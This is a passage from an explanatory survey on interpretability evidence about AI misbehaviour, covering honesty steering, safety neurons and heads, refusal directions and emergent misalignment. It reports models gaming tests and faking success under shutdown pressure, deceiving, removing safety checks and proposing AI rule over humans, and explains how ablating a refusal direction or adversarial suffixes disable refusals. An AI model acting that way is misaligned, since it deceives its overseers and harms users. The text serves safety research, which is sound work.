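| Honest answers on MASK from a version fine-tuned on risky financial data | 46% | 79% | 75% |

The games are rounds of Among Us, in which two impostors have to lie to the rest of the crew to win. Because the direction worked in such different settings, it probably represents more than the training scenarios. The third result is notable because the direction came from the model before the fine-tuning that made it misaligned. Steering only partly repaired the model, reducing the share of misaligned answers from 41% to between 21% and 24%, whereas the original model gave none.

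The impostors steered with the target method may have lost partly because they played worse, since that method lowered the model's exam score so much. The mirror method did much less damage, so its 80% is better evidence that impostors lost because they were honest. The comparisons also don't include steering with unrelated directions of equal size, so other explanations are possible.

Another experiment suggests that the direction works partly by changing how the model processes its prompt. On scenarios like those used to find the direction, the instruction to deflect lowered the model's honesty score from 93 to 24. Steering every token with the target method raised the score to 77, but steering only the response tokens raised it to 42. Much of the effect may therefore come from weakening the instruction to deflect. These tests also don't remove the direction from a model that is already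 honest, so they can't show that the model's honesty normally depends on the direction.

*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, is less encouraging, but it is weak evidence because it covers only one small model, Gemma-2-2B, and the forum's automated filter rejected it under a rule against text written with the help of language models. The experiments follow up Anthropic's work on emotion directions in Claude. In the test, the model has failed seven times to fix some code and faces shutdown if its eighth attempt fails, but it can fake success.

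Adding a direction for calm and confidence raised cheating from 26% to 44% when the model could cheat by setting a variable that marked its solution as verified. The same direction lowered cheating from 46% to 8% when the model could copy answers from a file, and from 56% to 43% when it could send a false report to a server. Subtracting the direction lowered cheating in both scenarios where this was tested, to 4% with the variable and 0% with the file. A researcher who tested only the first scenario might have concluded that calm and confidence promote cheating.

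The author also trained a probe to predict cheating from the model's responses, then subtracted the probe's direction while the model wrote new responses. When one model judged the results, the cheating rate changed by an average of zero points across three conditions. With another judge, it fell by an average of 9 points, almost entirely because of one condition.

Adding directions worked, whereas subtracting a probe's direction didn't. The post attributes this contrast to the type of intervention, but subtraction also worked when the direction came from stories about AI agents acting with or without authorisation, reducing cheating from 65% to 20% in one condition. The probe's direction may have been good for detecting cheating but had little influence on it. The author also subtracted it at a later layer than the one used for steering, perhaps after the model had used the relevant information.

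The measurements are too noisy to decide between these explanations. With only 30 to 50 responses per condition, the experiment could easily miss a change of 20 percentage points in one condition. Without steering, the cheating rate in the first scenario was 26% in one set of results and 80% in another, although versions of the same judge model scored both.

Changing a feature in both directions helps check whether it causes a behaviour. The post did this with a sparse autoencoder feature that predicted cheating, removing it in one set of runs and forcing it to a high value in another. Both changes raised cheating by about 25 points. If the feature promoted cheating, removing it should have lowered the rate, so both interventions probably disrupted the model's reasoning more generally.

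### Other parts of the network can compensate

An ablation can leave behaviour unchanged even if the model normally relies on what researchers removed. Suppose one attention head adds 3 points to the model's score for a cheating edit, and a second adds nothing. When researchers ablate the first head, the second responds to the change in the residual stream and adds 2.5 points. The score falls by only 0.5, so the first head looks unimportant. McGrath and colleagues described this kind of self-repair in 2023 and named it the Hydra effect.

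To detect self-repair, researchers can repeat the ablation while holding the second head's output at its original value. The score then falls by the full 3 points. This test also distinguishes self-repair from ordinary redundancy, in which the second head was already contributing and its output doesn't change when the first head is removed.

Models can also recover from steering, sometimes visibly. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects while boosting an unrelated sparse autoencoder feature at every token. When they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities while boosting a feature for body positions, it began to write about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a much better answer, although that answer still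 included an irrelevant law of optics.

The model openly restarted and improved in 3.8% of its steered answers. Four smaller models did so in less than 1%, and the researchers found no restarts in 7,892 answers without steering. They counted only explicit restarts, so less obvious recoveries may be more common. In a causal test, the measured effect of steering can therefore depend on which part of an answer researchers score, because a model may follow the steering for several sentences and then correct itself.

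To find out where the recovery came from, McKenzie and colleagues turned off steering and had the model continue the off-topic beginnings of steered answers. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, versus 2% to 3% in a matched comparison with steering. The model's own off-topic text was therefore enough to make it restart, without any ability to detect the steering.

It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. While still steered, it scored 54.5 for relevance when it continued from its own correction, 30.4 when it continued from ordinary on-topic text of the same length, and 8.7 with neither. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from more helpful wording in the correction, internal processes that resist the steering, or both.

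The researchers also identified 26 features associated with self-correction and removed them. The rate of successful restarts fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features that were active about as often and as strongly gave a rate of 4.2%, which was within the margin of error of the original. On 20 new prompts, removing the 26 features reduced successful restarts by 30% to 45%. This is good evidence that these features contribute to self-correction, but most of the restarts happened without them.

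### The subspace illusion

Patching a single direction seems more precise than patching a whole component, but it can activate a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network. It takes a number x and computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x). Its output is

0 × first value + 2 × second value + 1 × third value

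so the output always equals x. The first hidden value varies with the input but never affects the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third does any work.

Now suppose researchers patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third value. The hidden values in the two runs are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), which differ by 4/√2 along the direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 5, as it would if the patch had found where the network stores its input, even though the third value is still 1. The output changes because the patch raises the second value, which is normally 0, by an amount that depends on the difference in the first value, which normally has no effect on the output.

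Transformers have many dimensions in which this can happen. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden values but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation space therefore have no effect on later computation.

Makelov and colleagues tested for the problem in GPT-2 small using sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gave something to. The model should supply "Mary". They searched for directions carrying information about which name came first, using *distributed alignment search*. This method adjusts a direction step by step until patching it has the desired effect on the output. The table shows how far each patch moved the model towards the wrong name. At 100%, the model would on average have no preference between the two names.

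| What they patched | Shift towards the wrong name | Shift without the part that has no effect on later layers |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP in one layer | −8% | – |
| A direction within that MLP | 47% | 14% |
| A direction in the residual stream | 141% | 128% |

Patching the direction within the MLP had a sizeable effect, although patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct name. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part that later layers couldn't read. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test. Makelov and colleagues suggest that fact-editing methods may also use dormant routes, which would help explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that tracing had not identified.

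In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that normal activations also vary in dimensions that later layers ignore, so a genuine direction may also have an ignored part. In the tiny network, even the third hidden value fails their version of the test. When they keep only the part of its direction that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5.

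This counterexample works only if we don't rescale the shortened vector. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5. But the same calculation gives 5 for the misleading direction too, because the parts that affect the output point the same way in both cases. We therefore can't tell from this tiny network whether the test would work in a real model. Makelov and colleagues note that the network's labels are somewhat artificial, since rotating the hidden values would make the two directions swap roles.

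Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the direction in the MLP made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. They regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure, and they often see far higher success rates in their own work. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually perform the same task together, so a patch that moves the model almost halfway to the other answer is important even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

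The dispute is partly about what researchers want to know. The patch reveals something about how the model can behave, but explaining why a model misbehaved requires knowing what it normally does. The −8% result for the whole MLP is strong evidence that the model normally gets this information elsewhere. When a direction has a much larger effect than the component that contains it, researchers should suspect that the patch has created a route the model doesn't normally use.

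### Several mechanisms can fit the same results

Even a successful set of interventions may not identify a single mechanism. To test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm, researchers swap internal values between runs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called interchange intervention accuracy, and more than one algorithm can score 100% for the same network.

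In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it could check separately for "only the first" and "only the second". The researchers tested two candidate algorithms and found perfect matches for both in the same network, each in several places. They also found many parts of the network that could each reproduce its behaviour without error, and several valid interpretations of each part.

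Larger models perform many more tasks, which gives researchers more ways to rule out wrong explanations, but they also contain many more places where an explanation could match. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may not always be necessary. If two explanations both predict the model's behaviour and let researchers control it, either may be good enough for practical purposes.

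The problem becomes much worse if researchers use a very flexible method to translate activations into the variables of an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted translation can match any network to any algorithm. In their experiments, language models with random weights scored 100% on the task of choosing between two names. These models had learned nothing, so the score came from the translation, though researchers would have credited it to the model.

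Restricting the translation to linear functions avoids this result, and steering, ablation and patching along a direction are all linear. But models may store some information in ways that linear methods can't capture, and Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. They did find that the translation needed for a perfect score became simpler as models were trained, so a match that needs only a simple translation is more informative. As with probes, an untrained copy of the network is a useful baseline.

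The same ambiguity can affect explanations of misbehaviour. An agent might cheat after repeated failures because it represents its situation as desperate, or because it represents the task as impossible. If the two representations always occur together, a direction found by comparing cheating runs with honest ones will probably contain both, and the effect of steering along it will fit either explanation. Researchers would have to separate the two, for instance by giving the agent an impossible task with nothing at stake.

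### The minimum tests for a causal claim

Each test in this table addresses a different way an intervention can mislead. The last two are needed only in the circumstances described.

| Test | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Add the direction at several strengths, and subtract it | Any disturbance changes the behaviour, whichever way researchers push |
| Ablate the direction, or patch in its value from a matched run, in cases where the model misbehaves without steering | The direction can cause the behaviour but normally doesn't |
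| Repeat these interventions with many unrelated directions of equal size | The effect isn't specific to the concept |
| Measure performance on ordinary tasks, and check how far the activations move from their usual range | The intervention has damaged the model |
| Use new scenarios that played no part in choosing the direction, layer or strength | The effect is limited to the original scenarios or is due to luck |
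| If ablation has no effect, repeat it with later components held at their original values | Other parts of the network have compensated |
| If a search found the direction by optimising its effect, patch the whole component too, and repeat the search on an untrained network | The search has created a route or a match that the trained model doesn't use |

A developer who only wants to reduce cheating could skip the ablation tests, because steering can be useful even if it works through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. But researchers need evidence from ablation or patching to claim that a pattern contributes to cheating when nobody is steering the model.

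## Judging claims that a component makes a model safe

Some interventions on one part of a network have such large effects that researchers say the model's safety is located there. Since 2024, papers have reported "safety neurons", "safety heads", "safety layers" and a "refusal direction". Nearly all use "safety" to mean that a chat model declines harmful requests. A model could decline every harmful request and still cheat on programming tasks or deceive its user, so these findings are more about refusal than about safety in general.

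### Four roles in a refusal

A component that contributes to a refusal could be doing any of four things:

- recognising that the request contains harmful content
- passing that information on to the tokens and layers where the reply takes shape
- deciding to refuse, meaning that it tips the model from complying to declining
- wording the refusal, for example by making "I'm sorry" more likely

Real networks may not divide the work this neatly, and one component could do several of these things.

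Suppose a model has one neuron for each of the four roles, and each neuron's activation averages 9 on harmful requests and 1 on harmless ones. Researchers who rank neurons by this difference will give all four the same score. Ablating any one of them may also stop the model from refusing, because each neuron depends on the one before it. Even ablating the wording neuron could look like a loss of safety if the researchers count refusals by searching for phrases like "I'm sorry".

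Ablation can also stop refusals by removing a component that has no special connection to harm. For example, a head that helps the model keep track of the user's request could be necessary for refusing and for many other tasks, just as the cheating agent needed the test file's location in order to cheat.

To tell the roles apart, researchers need cases where some kinds of component should be active and others should not. The table shows when each kind should be active, assuming the model uses the same decision for every kind of refusal.

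| Role | The user asks whether a passage is harmful, and the model correctly says yes | The model declines a harmless request that it can't carry out | The model refuses a harmful request using only a code word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising harm | Active | Inactive | Active |
| Passing it on | Active | Inactive | Active |
| Deciding to refuse | Inactive | Active | Active |
| Usual wording of a refusal | Inactive | Active | Inactive |

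These cases don't show whether a component recognises harm or passes information about it to later tokens. Researchers could test this by blocking the component suspected of passing the information on, then checking whether the model still represents the harm at the tokens where the harmful content appears but not at the end of the prompt.

### Neurons that safety training changed

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained three open models of about 7 billion parameters to follow instructions, then trained a copy of each to prefer harmless replies. They ran both versions of each model on the same text and ranked the neurons by how much their activations differed between the two. As the version without safety training wrote its replies, they replaced the activations of its 20,000 top-ranked neurons (3% to 6% of the total) with those from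 the safety-trained version.

On the main set of harmful prompts, copying the chosen neurons gave Llama 2 and Mistral nearly the full benefit of safety training, and Gemma about 80% of it. On three other sets, the models gained between about two-thirds and all of the benefit. Copying the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect.

These results are good evidence that the chosen neurons account for most of what the training changed. They are weaker evidence about which components make the model safe. The training method could only rescale the activity of MLP neurons, so every difference between the two versions had to start there, and the study could not have found an attention head responsible for safety. The random neurons were also a weak comparison, because Chen and colleagues chose the safety neurons whose activity had changed the most, so copying random ones changes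 the model less.

When Chen and colleagues trained models to be more helpful rather than safer, the neurons that changed most overlapped heavily with the safety neurons. They copied the activations of about 15,000 shared neurons from a helpfulness-trained model into a safety-trained one, which became more helpful and less safe. Copying in the other direction had the opposite effect. The same neurons can therefore make a model safer or more helpful, depending on their activations, so "safety neurons" is a misleading name for them.

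The role of the safety neurons is also unclear. Some of the top-ranked ones in Llama 2 promote conjunctions, closing brackets or words about food. At least eight of the ten listed in the paper are in layers 26 to 30 of 32, close enough to the output that they may mainly affect wording. But a classifier using the safety neurons' activations at the end of the prompt predicted with 79.4% accuracy whether the reply would be harmful on unfamiliar test sets, so some of them carry relevant information before the reply begins. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they identified which neurons affect safety but not how.

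Later papers make stronger claims. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) selects neurons that are active on harmful text but not on ordinary text. Switching off these neurons in Qwen3-8B raised the rate of harmful replies by an average of 25.85% across languages, while switching off random neurons had a negligible effect. The paper calls the selected neurons the "primary causal drivers of safety". The experiment supports "causal", but establishing "primary" would require comparing them with other candidates, such as attention heads.

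*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) calls its safety neurons "irreplaceable", partly because training them improved safety more than training random neurons from the same layers. This comparison doesn't rule out other sets of neurons that would have worked equally well. Both papers also found that models were safer in languages for which they had more safety neurons. More training data in a language could produce both the neurons and the safer behaviour.

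Switching off random neurons may be a weak control in general. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's processing, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. If other models are similar, most randomly chosen neurons have little effect at any given moment. A fairer control would switch off neurons that are just as active on the same prompts but respond to something else, such as the topic.

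Some researchers define safety neurons by their importance instead of their activity. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for neurons that are consistently crucial for handling harmful queries. This rules out neurons that are active but unused, though it could still pick out neurons that many of the model's other abilities also depend on.

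*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) selects neurons by how much they contribute to the residual stream along a refusal direction r. A neuron with activation a adds a times a fixed vector w to the stream, so this contribution is a(w·r). The paper argues that neurons can't directly detect which token is harmful, because each works on one token's stream and can't compare tokens. But that stream already contains information that earlier attention heads have brought in from other tokens, so a neuron could recognise harm by being the first component to respond to the combination of "pick" and "my neighbour's lock". Selecting neurons by their contribution to refusal would also tend to miss a neuron that recognised harm without contributing to refusal directly.

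### Attention heads that refusal depends on

In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) disabled the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-2-7b-chat one at a time and ranked them by how much this changed the model's processing of harmful requests. Most heads made almost no difference. When they disabled the top-ranked head for each request, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 4% to 64%, but its scores on five ordinary reasoning and knowledge tests fell only slightly.

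The size of the effect depended on the method used to disable an attention head. One method disrupted which tokens the head attended to, and the other shrank its output. When heads were chosen for their effect across a whole set of requests, the first method raised the rate of harmful answers by more than 60 percentage points on average, while the second raised it by at most two points. The two methods also identified mostly different heads.

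Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads extract information about harm, and suggest that redundancy in the network hides the importance of some of them. A head that attends to the wrong tokens might also add misleading information to the residual stream, which could disrupt refusal even if the model can normally refuse without that head.

A further experiment replaced all of the model's attention parameters with those from before its safety training. The model stayed almost as safe, even though disabling a single attention head can break refusal. Probably the heads learned to gather the relevant information during earlier training on ordinary text, and safety training then taught other components to act on it. This would make the heads recognisers or carriers, and would explain why the important heads in Llama-2-7b-chat overlapped with those in Vicuna, a model built from the same base.

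*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) used a refusal direction to choose which heads to ablate. It concludes that safety is "concerningly concentrated" in a small number of heads and proposes spreading it over more. This is sensible regardless of where the model decides to refuse, because a model that stops refusing when a few parts fail is fragile. But the result doesn't show that these heads make the decision, because we would also expect a few heads to be necessary if they only carried information to a decision made elsewhere.

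### Layers in the middle of the network

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* identifies a small group of adjacent middle layers as crucial for distinguishing malicious questions from normal ones. The researchers first observed how activations varied from layer to layer, then located the group precisely by rescaling parameters and using over-rejection, the refusal of harmless questions.

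If activations for harmful and harmless questions begin to diverge at some layer, information that distinguishes them is available by that layer. The model may have detected the harm there, or an attention head may have copied the result from another token. The paper also reports that keeping these layers fixed during later training preserved much of the model's safety. Developers can use that result, but it shows only that changing them can damage refusal. These layers may still depend on others to produce a refusal.

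*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes refusal to MLPs and to blocks in the middle of the network. It studied two pairs of models; the models in each pair share a design but had different safety training. Comparing them can reveal what the training changed, but it can miss an ability that both models already had, such as recognising harmful content. The attention heads that Zhou and colleagues studied suggest that refusal may rely heavily on such abilities.

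### One refusal direction or several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) combined the two ways of picking a component in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. For each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, they subtracted the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones, at various layers and token positions, to get candidate directions. They then selected the direction that most effectively stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, while changing little else in the model's behaviour.

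On new instructions, removing the direction led models to answer many harmful requests that they normally refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Most models' scores on general tests stayed within the margin of error, but accuracy consistently fell on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The changes in refusal are much stronger evidence than a difference in activity, because they show that most of these models' refusals on the tested prompts depended on the chosen direction.

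Models could still refuse harmful requests after the component was removed. Qwen 72B answered 78% of a separate set of harmful requests after the removal, but Llama-2 70B answered only 4.4%. Both models had their default system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Llama-2 refused far less often without its system prompt, so the prompt apparently supported refusal through a mechanism that the removal left intact.

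The search also looked for one effective direction per model, so it couldn't show that there was only one. *Minionese* (2026) describes 2025 work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal. These directions form a cone, which is the set of all combinations of a few basic directions with no negative weights. Wollschläger and colleagues also argue that researchers must account for nonlinear effects before counting two directions as separate mechanisms. Even if two directions are at right angles in one layer, later layers may combine them.

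*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions differed, and those for safety and content policy were closer to each other than to those for requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Yet steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more requests that a model should refuse and refusing more harmless ones. Ablation, however, showed that several refusal components remained. The paper uses sparse autoencoders to explain these results as a shared core of refusal features plus features specific to each kind of refusal that shape its style.

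An invented example shows how distinct directions can have the same effect. Let the first of three entries be the shared core, and suppose safety refusals have the direction (1, 1, 0) and refusals of unclear requests have (1, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, is 0.5. Adding either direction raises the core by 1, so both cause refusals. If researchers ablate the safety direction when the activation is (1, 0, 1), the result is (0.5, −0.5, 1). Half of the core remains, so the model may still refuse. Researchers might therefore report one mechanism if they only steered the model, but two if they only compared directions.

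### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues call their direction the refusal direction because of its effect, but say it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead. When they added it to Gemma 7B and asked for the health benefits of yoga, the model declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The direction may have made the model treat yoga as harmful, or it may have caused a refusal and the model then wrote a reason for it.

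In another 2025 paper, a different Zhao and colleagues from those who studied neurons tried to separate harmfulness from refusal. According to *Minionese*, they found a harmfulness direction at the tokens of the instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens after it, and used interventions to show that the two mechanisms were separable. Some jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

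This distinction may reconcile two earlier results that seem to conflict. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes, strings of text that stop a model from refusing, did not significantly alter its representation of harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues found that one such suffix reduced activation along the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B almost to the level seen with harmless requests, whereas random text of the same length did not. They present this as a contrast with the earlier finding, but both could be right if one direction represents harm and another represents refusal.

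The eight attention heads that wrote most strongly along the refusal direction normally attended to the harmful instruction. With the suffix present, they attended more to the suffix and wrote much less along the direction. This suggests that these heads carry information about the request to where the model forms its refusal. The evidence comes from one suffix and one small model.

A component that detects harmful requests can work correctly in a model that still complies with them. A monitor that reads that component might catch such a request even when one that reads the refusal direction would detect nothing unusual.

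### Choosing neurons by what they contribute

Two November 2026 papers from Anthropic's fellowship programme choose neurons by what they add to the residual stream as well as by what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows why both matter. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the word "John" when the text concerns either a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention "John", so its output shows much more clearly what the neuron does. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

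*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tests whether individual neurons are useful for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selects neurons in open models using three kinds of evidence: the passages that activate each neuron most, an automated description of the neuron, and a J-lens readout of the words it promotes. Unlike a probe, this method needs no labelled examples.

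The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. The detection results show that some neurons respond to harmful content, the first of the four roles, and the steering results show that adding a neuron's vector can change behaviour. Neither set of results shows that an ordinary refusal depends on these neurons.

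The labels also need harder tests than most researchers have given them. Tigges and colleagues could predict with 95% accuracy, from a written description, whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but they used random text for comparison. A harder test would also check that a neuron labelled "harmful request" does not fire on a history of famous poisonings, as it should not if the label is right.

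Shone and Dunlap also studied model organisms with hidden behaviours. Some had backdoors, like the sleeper agents. Others had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, or had acquired a trait through subliminal learning, in which a model is trained on another model's output that has no obvious connection to the trait. They compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model, which helped reveal the neurons behind the trained behaviour and helped an auditor find undisclosed behaviours. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses neurons' existing functions. A neuron behind a hidden behaviour may therefore have an ordinary purpose too, just as Chen and colleagues' safety neurons also affected helpfulness.

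Their last case study concerns unlearning, training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, here about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the ones that generalised best seemed to work through backdoor-like mechanisms. A component that keeps such a model's answers safe may therefore only be controlling access to facts the model still has.

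### Questions to ask about a safety component

- How did the researchers pick it? A large difference in activity is compatible with all four roles. A large effect from ablation is also compatible with a part that refusal needs only because nearly everything does.
- What could the search have found? A study that trains or examines only neurons can't show that heads matter less.
- Was the control a fair one? It should be as active as the chosen component on the same prompts, or should have changed as much during training.
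- Is the component active when the model discusses harm without refusing, or refuses without any harm being involved?
- What happens if the researchers restore the component to its state before safety training? If the model still refuses, whatever safety training added is probably elsewhere.
- Can the model refuse without it, for instance with a different system prompt, in another language, or for a different kind of request?
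- How did the researchers measure safety? Counting apologies mostly tests wording, so they should also judge whether the replies are harmful.

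## A worked case of broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this *emergent misalignment*, and *Nature* published their paper in January 2026. Researchers have since tried to decode, predict, induce and remove the internal patterns behind it, so we can use this one behaviour to check all five claims from the opening section.

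### The behaviour

The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, whereas the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time. According to Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. In one answer, it proposed that AI should enslave humanity. The questions gave the model ample opportunity for such answers (one asked what it would do as ruler of the world), so 20% is not an estimate for everyday conversations. Nature Asia lists several other affected models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

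Other bad training data has the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced broad misalignment by training on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not make the model misaligned. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

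In these experiments, a language model had written the bad answers on instruction, so the fine-tuned model might have picked up malice from their wording. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. The model wrote its own answers and received only a score, but it still became misaligned in many of the tests. Wang and colleagues suggest that training may have drawn on something the model already represented.

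### What fine-tuning changes in the activations

Wang and colleagues looked for that representation using a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-4o's activations on ordinary pre-training text. They gave GPT-4o 44 prompts that might draw out harmful answers, both before and after fine-tuning, and ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity had increased. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that influenced misalignment most.

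The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm. Across all the datasets examined, the change in the toxic-persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned fine-tuned models from the aligned ones. This is strong evidence that researchers can decode the difference, although the test classified whole models and not individual answers.

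OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the features whose activity fell after fine-tuning. The one that fell most, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, is normally active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Fine-tuning on bad advice therefore weakened a feature linked to the model's usual role, as well as strengthening features linked to unpleasant characters.

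Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found a direction for misalignment without a sparse autoencoder, by taking the difference between a fine-tuned model's mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Models fine-tuned on different datasets gave similar directions, mostly with cosine similarities above 0.8, which led the researchers to describe a convergent representation of misalignment. Anthropic's persona vectors, also from 2025, are again differences of means, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), but the method starts from a written description of a trait such as "evil". Researchers can therefore compute a persona vector before any fine-tuning, then check whether fine-tuning moves the model along it.

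Open models show much the same changes as GPT-4o. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers between 17% and 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation became more active, and features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active. However, most of the 200 features that rose or fell furthest had no apparent connection to alignment. The researchers chose about 30 candidates per model by reading descriptions of the features, so the list of "persona" features partly reflects what they were looking for.

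Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on insecure code and found a direction in each that separated "aligned and misaligned activations" with 99.6% accuracy. The comparison was between the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts, so the direction could have scored this well by detecting any consistent effect of the fine-tuning, whether or not that effect was related to misalignment. Syed also trained one model on secure code and found no separation, with an effect size of zero. This control may not rule that out, because fine-tuning normally changes activations at least slightly, and an effect size of exactly zero might mean that the secure-code training had no effect on the model.

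### Predicting misalignment before it appears

Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data to test whether the toxic-persona feature could serve as an early warning of misalignment. The feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only when the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The increased activity was therefore an early sign that a larger share of bad data would cause misalignment. However, the models trained on 5% bad data never became measurably misaligned, so the experiment doesn't show that the feature predicted how those models would behave.

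The feature might still have detected a real problem that the test prompts missed. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that diluting bad data with good data can produce a model that behaves well on standard questions but becomes broadly misaligned when a prompt resembles the bad data. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but its toxic-persona feature was more active than in a model trained not to cheat. In other tests, the cheating model was more likely to deceive users and remove safety checks.

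Anthropic's researchers tried to forecast even earlier, using persona vectors to flag training data likely to shift a model's character before training. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, also made predictions from the original model, but without using a direction for any trait. They averaged its activations on the bad training data, then measured how far each new prompt's activation lay from that average. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect reverse ordering, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

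This correlation probably overstates how well distance would predict the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts into groups of up to 20 and averaged the scores in each group, which removes much of the variation between prompts. They also reported the best layer for each combination, though many other layers showed the same pattern. For three of the four datasets (all but insecure code), open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the training data, so part of the effect could come from the freedom those prompts gave the model.

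When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of a question, harmfulness scores could vary by more than 50 points out of 100, and distance predicted almost none of this variation. A direction fitted to predict harmfulness scores did better, with correlations from 0.53 to 0.75 in three models. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how aligned the answers to particular prompts would be afterwards.

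Predicting when misalignment will begin during training has been less successful. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) tracked changes in the fine-tuned weights and in the size of the training updates, but neither coincided reliably with changes in behaviour. The model's representations kept shifting back and forth whether it was becoming more or less aligned.

### Inducing misalignment by steering

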